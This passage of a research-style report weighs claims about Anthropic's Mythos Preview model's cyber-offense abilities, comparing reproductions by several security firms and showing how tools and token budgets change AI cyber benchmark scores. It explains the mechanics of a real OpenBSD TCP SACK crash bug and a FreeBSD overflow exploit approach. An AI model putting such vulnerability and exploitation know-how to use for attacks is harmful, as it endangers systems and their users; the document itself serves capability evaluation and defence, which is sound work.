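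Epoch AI thought the practical benefit might be fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. Fewer false alarms are plausible, because a model that can write an exploit can check whether a flaw is real. The prediction about severity has held up less well. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but software maintainers have since given many of Claude's findings lower severity ratings.

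### The charge that the announcement was marketing

Anthropic sells AI models, so an announcement that its newest one is too dangerous to sell also serves as advertising. After the curl scan, Stenberg called the hype mostly marketing. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, advised companies' security staff to focus on the work that such tools create for them rather than on the marketing. Other sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that no wave of disasters followed GPT-5.5's release.

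The announcement was also hard to check. Carlini and colleagues claimed exploits for every major operating system and browser, but over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they could not publish the details. Instead they published a hash of each secret document, a short code computed from the text that would let them prove later that they had the document in April. They admitted that a hash proves nothing about what the document contains. The system card has only about seven pages on cyber skill and does not compare the model with a fuzzer or any other conventional tool.

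Epoch AI replied that the comparison with GPT-5.5 often used the early checkpoint, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Their scores differed on harder tests. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would force people to patch software much faster.

AISI, which had no commercial interest in Mythos Preview, also found a clear improvement over earlier models. Its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Carlini and colleagues reported that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had not broken into a machine remotely, though it could take full control of one on which it already had an account.

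The claim that Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits has held up in tests that outsiders designed. If Anthropic wanted publicity, that would not change those results or the number of exploits counted. The claim of a similar leap in finding flaws had much weaker support in April. Many discoveries followed, but they cannot establish that claim without a record of how much searching produced them.

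## Attempts to reproduce the Mythos findings with released models

Within days of the announcement, security firms began testing Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws. They gave models already available to the public the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicly described. If those models also found the flaws, finding them did not require a new ability.

Most of the tests used two bugs: CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD buffer overflow that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had both exploited, and a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that is much harder to spot. The firms reached different conclusions largely because they gave the models different amounts of help, from a single function with a hint to a subsystem of 29,000 lines.

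### The OpenBSD bug

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers every byte it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge what has arrived. With an option called SACK, a receiver can report that it has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, and the sender then resends only the four missing bytes. The sender keeps a list of these gaps. When a new acknowledgement shows that a gap has been filled, OpenBSD deletes that gap from the list. If the acknowledgement also reveals a new gap further on, OpenBSD attaches a record of it to the last record in the list.

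Carlini and colleagues describe two mistakes in this code. It checks where an acknowledged range ends but not where it starts. Also, if one acknowledgement both deletes the only gap and reveals a new one, the list is empty and the code has nothing to attach the new record to, so the system writes to an invalid address and crashes.

The range has to start at or before the beginning of the gap and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the gap. A range can meet both of these seemingly contradictory conditions because TCP's numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose, on a 12-hour clock, that the gap starts at 1 and the highest acknowledged byte is 3. An attacker sends a range starting at 8. Going forward from 8 to 1 takes five hours and going back takes seven, so OpenBSD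 treats 8 as coming before 1. Going forward from 3 to 8 also takes five hours, so OpenBSD treats 8 as coming after 3.

Legitimate connections never compare numbers that far apart, but the missing check lets an attacker choose a start about two billion bytes away and crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. To explain the bug, a model has to connect the missing check, the write to an empty list and the wraparound. The FreeBSD flaw is visible in one function.

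### AISLE's tests of small models

The most widely quoted test came from AISLE, which found many of curl's recent CVEs. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities using several companies' models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described cutting the faulty function out of FreeBSD's code and showing it to eight models. The prompt stated that the function handled login data from the network and that the data's length came from the incoming packet. Each model answered once, without tools.

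All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. It had been available since August 2025 and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

Fort then told the models which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. All seven models whose answers he graded proposed the right general technique. He also told them that the full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow could carry only 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting its attack across several messages. None of the small models thought of that, though several suggested other ways round the limit, which nobody tested. Fort suggested that this creative step set Mythos Preview apart. However, Opus 4.6, a released model, had found its own way to deliver an oversized attack in Calif's session, with tools and a person guiding it.

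The models' results differed much more on the OpenBSD bug. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20b, explained the whole chain and proposed essentially the same fix OpenBSD had adopted. Another open-weight model, Kimi K2, explained much of it. The other six did worse, including Qwen3 32B, which described the code as secure. Each model again had only one attempt, so a rerun might rank them differently.

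Fort also tested whether models could recognise safe code. He used a short Java program that appears to put a user's text into a database command but discards the text and uses a fixed word. GPT-OSS-20b and o3 noticed this. Many larger or newer models did not, and neither did GPT-OSS-120b, which had done best on OpenBSD. Fort calls this a "jagged frontier", meaning that skill at security tasks does not rise steadily with a model's size or price.

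A test on one short program is weak evidence for that idea. Most models tried it only once, and o4-mini was right in one of its three tries. Fort also writes in his summary that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but his detailed results list three of them as partial or borderline passes.

### Flagging code that is already safe

A reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort agreed that this was a fair test. On 9 April he published a larger test that gave six models the flawed and repaired versions three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one. The usual mistake was to claim that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, although the program stores the length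 as a number that cannot be negative.

Only GPT-OSS-120b assessed the repaired function correctly all three times, which is still consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 63%.

False alarms matter so much because most code is sound. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of sound functions. In 1,000 functions, it will report one real flaw and 666 false ones, so about 0.15% of its reports will be true, which makes it almost useless to a maintainer. Even if it flagged only 2% of sound functions, about 5% of its reports would be true, the share that curl's maintainers struggled with in 2025.

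The real rate may be better than two-thirds, because a repaired function is an unusually hard case. It still copies network data into a small fixed space, and only the added check makes it safe. Most functions contain nothing so suspicious. But large programs contain many functions that look dangerous on their own and are safe because another function has already checked the data. A model given one function at a time does not have those checks in its input.

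### From one function to a whole subsystem

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave models much less help in the test reported in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Each model received the whole file containing the flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus had eight attempts at each bug. None of the 80 answers earned full marks.

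That zero partly reflects strict marking. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 named the right function first in two of its eight answers but did not describe the overflow fully enough. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven, each time after describing a different bug. The failure on OpenBSD was clearer. Opus 4.6 missed the bug in all eight answers, and Qwen was the only model to name the right function first, which it did once. Eight misses are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%. There is no equivalent rate for Mythos Preview, because Carlini and colleagues mention only one successful run out of about a thousand on OpenBSD.

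The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. Semgrep's scores suggest that Opus 4.6 then noticed the missing check and the bad write on OpenBSD every time, but recognised the wraparound only once in eight attempts. GPT-5.4 never recognised it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, quotes AISLE's prompt, which told the models to consider "sequence number wraparound". So AISLE gave its models the part of the answer that larger models usually missed, and six of its eight models still failed.

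Vidoc Security, which sells a product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, got much better results from two of the same models. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how the company ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, a free coding agent. Vidoc told the model which file to examine. The model divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could open any other file to check a possible flaw. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, one of which was the faulty function.

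Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, along with a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never found it. Neither model fully reproduced Anthropic's findings in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, or wolfSSL, another cryptography library. The best wolfSSL run identified a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what an attacker could do with it.

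On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 scored 0 of 8 in Semgrep's test and 3 of 3 in Vidoc's. If the two tests had been the same, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The marking differed, and Vidoc published prompt excerpts for FreeBSD and Botan but not for OpenBSD. Still, the most likely reason for the gap is that dividing the file made the model examine every part of it closely. This is a difference in elicitation, since the scaffold changed but the model was the same.

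Vidoc did not say how many false alarms the other 41 chunks of the FreeBSD file produced. It put the cost below $30 a file. At that rate, searching a thousand files would cost up to $30,000, which may be more than Anthropic paid for its thousand runs on OpenBSD.

The security company Theori gave its system the most code. In *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, Becker and Martin (2026) tested Xint Code, Theori's commercial product for automated code auditing. They pointed it at the part of each program that contained a flaw Anthropic had found, without naming a file or function. For OpenBSD, this was about 29,000 lines of networking code. Using Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together, Xint Code found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs and the FFmpeg flaw that Vidoc's runs had not fully reproduced. It probably also found the bug Anthropic had found in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines,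 but Anthropic had published too few details for Becker and Martin to be certain.

Becker and Martin also reported 12 other vulnerabilities, five in OpenBSD and seven in FFmpeg, none of which the maintainers had yet confirmed. The white paper's summary lists eleven of them as high severity, but its table lists nine. Becker and Martin criticised AISLE for not testing the search for the right code or the removal of false alarms. Their own paper does not state the number of false alarms or the number of scans they ran.

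Theori also argued that scanning one subsystem matched what Anthropic had done. But Carlini and colleagues describe asking the model to rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then working down the list. Before the scan began, Theori knew that each subsystem contained a serious flaw.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD bug | What the tester sells |
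|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, for AISLE | The faulty function with context, plus a hint for OpenBSD | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 in full | A system that finds and fixes flaws |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No full marks in 40 answers | No full marks in 40 answers | Code-scanning tools |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided into chunks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 3 of 3 each | Opus 4.6, 3 of 3; GPT-5.4, 0 of 3 | A product that finds and fixes flaws |
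| Becker and Martin, for Theori | A subsystem | Found | Found | An automated code-auditing product |

### AISLE's reply to its critics

Fort answers the complaint about isolated functions by arguing that a good scaffold supplies the same context automatically. *System Over Model* tests this with a deliberately simple scanner. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on where outside data enters, then a second request looks for bugs. Several further rounds try to reject each finding, and during these the model can search the rest of the code.

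Six models each ran three times in this scanner on the whole FreeBSD file. They found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. The extra rounds therefore seem to remove most of the false alarms but also some of the real finds, although only three of the six models were also in the earlier test. The 1 in 18 figure counts only false reports of this particular flaw, so a run that raised other false alarms in the repaired file would still have passed.

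Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest current model. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's checks. He and his coding assistants reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and some were real. The FreeBSD maintainer for the affected code confirmed one bug, and the security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. The work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. This is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs without anyone choosing the file. Fort did not say how many of the remaining findings were false, and he did not report finding the OpenBSD bug this way.

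In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an outsider who sells training courses in AI-assisted security research, repeated part of this work. clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, using two models that fit on a home computer. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that passed the scanner's checks. clearbluejar read all 30 and found that only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. GPT-OSS-20b detected the known flaw but dropped it because its votes were split.

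Those misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar reran Gemma on the faulty file, Gemma found the flaw all 17 times, and the finding passed GPT-OSS-20b's checks in 11 of 14 reruns. The false alarms were harder to get rid of. An added step that checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw cut Gemma's list from 30 to five. That step also kept the known flaw in all five trials where clearbluejar supplied the finding separately.

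AISLE's best evidence comes from its full product. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, has been examined by experts for decades. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, credits AISLE with finding three of the four CVEs in the September 2025 release, all 12 in January 2026 and five of seven in April. The maintainers accepted AISLE's fixes for ten of the 20. OpenSSL's January advisory, which Openwall (2026) republished, supports AISLE's claim by naming its researchers and the dates of their reports. Fifteen of the 20 had appeared before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic independently reported one of the April flaws 63 days after AISLE did.

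This record shows that people using released models could find unknown flaws in heavily tested code by late 2025. It is weaker evidence of how hard that was, because AISLE has not published the number of attempts, the cost or the false alarms. People also chose the targets and reviewed important reports, according to Fort's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. One reader suspected that OpenSSL was simply in poor condition, and passed on a claim that none of the 12 January flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's version of the library. Another wondered whether AISLE had designed its system around bugs it already expected to find. If either was right, the same system might find much less elsewhere, though the flaws it later found in curl make that less likely.

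The essay on Mythos Preview concluded that AISLE's test of isolated functions should not change anyone's view of the model. It relied heavily on Semgrep's results but overstated them, claiming that the models mostly failed even when shown only the faulty function. Semgrep reported that three of the five models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt. In an exchange with the essay's author, Fort replied that critics were confusing AISLE's experiments on tiny models with the performance of its real system, which had found six curl vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview's scan.

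That is a fair defence of AISLE's product, but it does not support the claim that small models are enough. The product uses a range of models, including Anthropic's. Fort's simple scanner reliably found only a few of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found, and he expected it to miss most of the rest.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI, the British institute that had tested Mythos Preview, measured the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones on a wider range of tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, found that the strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to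 ten months for most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

These figures support part of AISLE's argument. If open-weight models trail by only a few months, restricting access to a closed model cannot keep most of its skills out of reach for long. But AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, and warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

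Tests of Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, showed how large that jump was for exploits. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 could not use any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code, while the leading closed models succeeded with 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a task that no model had completed before Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of basic security knowledge. Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the next leading open model.

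### Which abilities were old

By April 2026, GPT-OSS-20b could recognise a simple flaw when shown the function that contained it. That model was eight months old and cheap to run. Recognising the OpenBSD bug was harder, but Vidoc's three successes and Theori's scan show that released models could do it in a suitable scaffold. Opus 4.6 had come out about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

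The evidence that released models can choose where to look is weaker. Every firm that rediscovered one of the bugs Anthropic had found started from a function, file or subsystem that it knew to be flawed. Scanning every file avoids the choice, but it costs more and produces many more false alarms. AISLE found flaws in OpenSSL without hindsight, so released models could already take part in a successful search, at least with experts choosing the program. Mythos Preview may still have been better at it. The essay on Mythos Preview quotes a report by XBOW, which sells automated security testing, that called the model "a major advance" in finding possible flaws from source code.

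How well a model rejected false findings depended largely on its tools. The small models did badly when they could only read a function, and better when a scaffold made them check each finding repeatedly. For memory errors, running the program works even better, because a standard tool can detect the errors as they happen. Carlini and colleagues report that they tested Opus 4.6 with such a tool and sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs, all of which were real. Mythos Preview still needed human checking. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that firms got the best results when experienced researchers separated exploitable flaws from noise. XBOW found the model better at auditing code than at validating exploits.

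None of the four firms reported that a model had written an exploit that took control of a machine. AISLE says it does not claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and argues that defenders need this ability less often than they need reliable discovery and repair. But Cheng and colleagues said exploitation was the ability that had worried Anthropic most, so the reproductions do not weaken the main reason for restricting the model. A developer that tested only whether a model could spot the FreeBSD overflow in the right function would have given Mythos Preview and GPT-OSS-20b the same score.

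## The same model with better tools and more computing

Semgrep and Vidoc got opposite results from Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD bug, but the two firms also used different prompts and graded the answers differently. To measure an elicitation gap directly, a tester keeps the model and the tasks the same, changes the setup and counts the successes again. In 2024 and 2025, researchers mainly added tools and allowed more attempts. In 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular raised the token budget.

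### Gains from simple tools, 2024 and 2025

Researchers at Project Zero, Google's security research team, had been building Project Naptime since mid-2023. Naptime is a scaffold that gives a language model tools for finding software flaws. In 2024 they tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of small, deliberately flawed programs that Meta had released earlier that year. In Meta's setup, the model read a whole program and had to reply with a single input that would exploit it, without writing out any reasoning. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). The model could take up to 16 steps, and it received the result of an automatic check on whether it had succeeded.

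They also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, which separates the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts. These were the average scores on the buffer overflow tests:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
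| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

The tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores far more than extra attempts did. With the original prompt, the model earned only partial credit, for inputs that happened to be about the right length, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 50% however many attempts they allowed.

On a second set of tests, which covered more complex memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% in Meta's paper to 76%. The tools account for only part of the gain, since twenty attempts and a better crash detector alone raised the score to 42%. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. After they removed it, the tools raised the score from 32% to 55%.

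Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested an agent on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles at high-school level (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). Google DeepMind had reported a success rate of 29%, and the best earlier agent had reached 72%. Palisade's agent solved 81 of the 85 puzzles the researchers kept, or 95%. It wrote out its reasoning before each command, saw its full history, had more hacking tools and made five attempts at each puzzle.

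Google DeepMind had tested a different model, so the rise from 29% to 95% isn't an elicitation gap. Palisade's trial runs give a fairer comparison. In a basic setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 puzzles with one attempt each and 43 with ten. In Palisade's best setup, with no other model involved, it solved 79 with five attempts each. Removing any one of the tools or settings that Palisade tested lowered the total by at most eight puzzles, so the gain probably came from many small improvements.

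Some of the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles were probably easy enough to solve at a glance. Memorised answers would have raised the scores in both setups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference of 36 puzzles.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker could improve a model cheaply and without outside help. The Princeton-led team tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, on 36 InterCode puzzles. With one attempt of up to 20 steps at each puzzle, the model solved 58% on average. The team then allowed eight hours of computing, costing less than $36, on an H100 AI chip.

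They tried five ways to use that time: giving the model more attempts, giving it longer attempts, having it rewrite its instructions after each failure, training it on its own successful solutions, and having it redesign its own scaffold. Rewriting the instructions worked best, with a result more than 40% above the starting point, which implies a success rate of over 81%. Part of that gain comes from comparing one attempt with several, but rewriting the instructions also beat simply repeating attempts. Making attempts longer brought diminishing gains because the model often got stuck repeating the same command.

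Repeated attempts help only when the attacker can start again from the same point. A live login page may lock the account after a few failures, but someone looking for a flaw in open-source software can run a private copy as often as they like. Heelan, Calif and AISLE all worked on software they could copy, so a test meant to anticipate discoveries like theirs should allow many attempts.

These benchmarks are now far too easy. Palisade declared InterCode-CTF saturated in 2024, and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* reports that models are saturating many established cyber benchmarks. Even AISI's newest tests do not stay hard for long, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows. The gains of 2024 were also large partly because the original setups let the models do so little. By 2025 OpenAI was giving o3 a kit of hacking tools and 12 attempts at each puzzle, so adding a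 debugger would no longer produce a jump like Naptime's. Developers still had to decide how long to let a model work.

### Raising the budget to 50 million tokens

Before late 2025, letting a model work for longer rarely changed the result much. Models lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025.

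AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on older and newer models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes some of the firm's tasks as self-contained tests of basic skills, kept private so that models cannot memorise them. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so both testers let models replace older parts of their record with a summary. They found that recent models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed, and use them well.

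In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

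The first doubling, from 2 to 4 million tokens, takes 2 million extra tokens, while the last, from 25 to 50 million, takes 25 million extra for the same gain.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only as the budget rose from 10 million towards 50 million tokens. That would be about six of the 71 tasks in AISI's full set. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

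*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from AISI, reports results for ten models, from o3 to Mythos Preview, on the 71 puzzles, with five attempts per puzzle. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though improvement here means any gain above one percentage point per tenfold increase in token budget, which is a low bar. The scores are therefore lower bounds, and the experiment did not find the point at which more tokens stop helping.

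### What the extra tokens cost

An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At $10 per attempt, trying each of the 71 puzzles five times would cost about $3,550 per model, which a large developer can easily afford.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much more expensive than showing that it has one. Testers need about 3,000 failures in a row to put an upper bound of 0.1% on a model's success rate. At $10 per attempt, that would cost $30,000 for a single task.

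Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes another way to read low scores, which is to divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On a task about misused cryptography, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, which cost $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On a longer task that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, which cost $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford those prices, even though both success rates are low.

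The measure fits cases where an attacker can try many times without consequences. Irregular acknowledges that it is less useful when a failed attempt alerts the defenders. Prices also change, so the firm suggests reporting the number of tokens alongside the dollar cost.

The average cost of a success depends on the budget for each attempt. Almost nothing succeeds on a very small budget, while on a very large one the tester also pays to continue attempts that went wrong long before. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget at which a success is cheapest. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker would pay, but it could miss abilities that appear only late in a long attempt. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to use a larger budget.

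### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* helps explain the logarithmic curve. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber puzzles, and for each compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person takes. The number of tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens.

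A larger budget lets a model complete longer tasks. If a test has about as many tasks that take one to two hours as tasks that take two to four, and so on for each doubling in length, each doubling of the budget will add roughly the same number of solved tasks. How the number of solved tasks grows with the budget therefore depends partly on which tasks the tester chose. A test made up only of 20-hour tasks might show no successes over a wide range of budgets and then a sudden rise.

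Many short attempts at a task can't replace one that is long enough. No model that AISI tested on The Last Ones, its 20-hour attack on a simulated company network, completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, the success rate may be zero or close to it, so even a thousand attempts would probably all fail.

However, the time a task takes a person is only loosely related to the number of tokens a model needs. Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for puzzles that take a person 8 to 12 hours. AISI adds that this relationship may change if models start to use tokens more efficiently.

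Once each attempt is long enough, starting again can work as well as continuing. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, though not on cyber tasks. Using ten shorter attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that models work on with tools, the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with the shorter attempts.

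*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. Their solutions kept improving throughout. At first, additional tokens helped more than independent new attempts would have, but that advantage eventually disappeared.

### The gap in months of progress

AISI also estimated models' time horizons at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models at the time, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

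That is a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and at that rate 2.8 doublings take about 13 months. Giving a model 20 times as many tokens therefore raised the measured horizon about as much as a year of progress in AI.

The 4.7-month estimate was itself a product of the low budget. AISI had measured it with 2.5 million tokens per task, and before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate...* gives the doubling times: 67 to 91 days at the lower budget and 40 to 50 days at the higher one. Each rate gives a different answer:

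| Trend | Doubling time | Time for 2.8 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's February 2026 estimate, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | About 13 months |
| Models from the past year, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 days | About 6 to 8 months |
| Models from the past year, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 days | About 4 to 5 months |

The right row depends on the question. If a developer always tests with 2.5 million tokens and wants to know how long it will be before its own test shows a 14-hour horizon, the lower-budget trends apply, and the newer one gives 6 to 8 months. If the question is how long ago the best model had only a 2-hour horizon with 50 million tokens, the higher-budget trend applies and gives 4 to 5 months. The 13-month figure is best read as the high end of the range.

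The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. When AISI described its puzzles earlier in the year, the longest took a person 12 hours. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted.

Doublings may not be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's trend includes models in the easy range, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon was 16 minutes. If cyber tasks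 follow the same pattern, some of the past doublings were relatively easy, and the 2.8 doublings from 2 hours to 14 would take longer than the table suggests.

Lyptus Research found a gap of similar size when it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The model's horizon, measured here at a 50% success rate, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the group's estimate of one doubling every 5.7 months. Each doubling of the token budget lengthened the horizon by about 70% in this test and about 57% in AISI's.

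### Why last year's gap can't be added to this year's score

In AISI's tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. If a developer tested a new model with few tokens and added a fixed correction based on an older model's gains, the correction would therefore be too small.

The Naptime results show how large the error can be. With the original prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%. Naptime's tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 2 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 80, to 100%. A tester who had measured the gain only on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have predicted 22% for GPT-4 Turbo.

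Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to be fairly capable before it can use complicated tools. It must ask for the right code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, all in one attempt. But the smaller models also scored low because the prompt did not mention that there was a vulnerability to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72%. The elicitation gap therefore varies even for a single model, depending on what the tester thinks to try.

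McFadyen and colleagues looked at where newer models' gains came from. On the cyber puzzles, newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on the ones they could solve. The token savings were smaller or absent on most of the other benchmarks. AISI also found that newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

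AISI kept its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, although it knew that this understated what the models could do. With a fixed low limit, the shortfall grows with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range, which shows both the trend across models and how much a low limit understates their abilities.

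The measured gap can also shrink because the tasks are too easy. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on AISI's longest puzzles, so a larger budget could not have improved it. A tester who saw no gain from extra tokens might wrongly conclude that the low budget had been enough.

A larger token budget probably doesn't explain how o3 found the flaw in the Linux kernel, since Heelan used 100 separate replies, each to a prompt of about 100,000 tokens, and o3 belongs to the generation that gained less from long attempts. A larger budget more plausibly helps explain exploits written in 2026, which took models hours of trial and error.

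### Where extra computing did not help

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million added 0.3 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million also added 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks by typing commands, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points.

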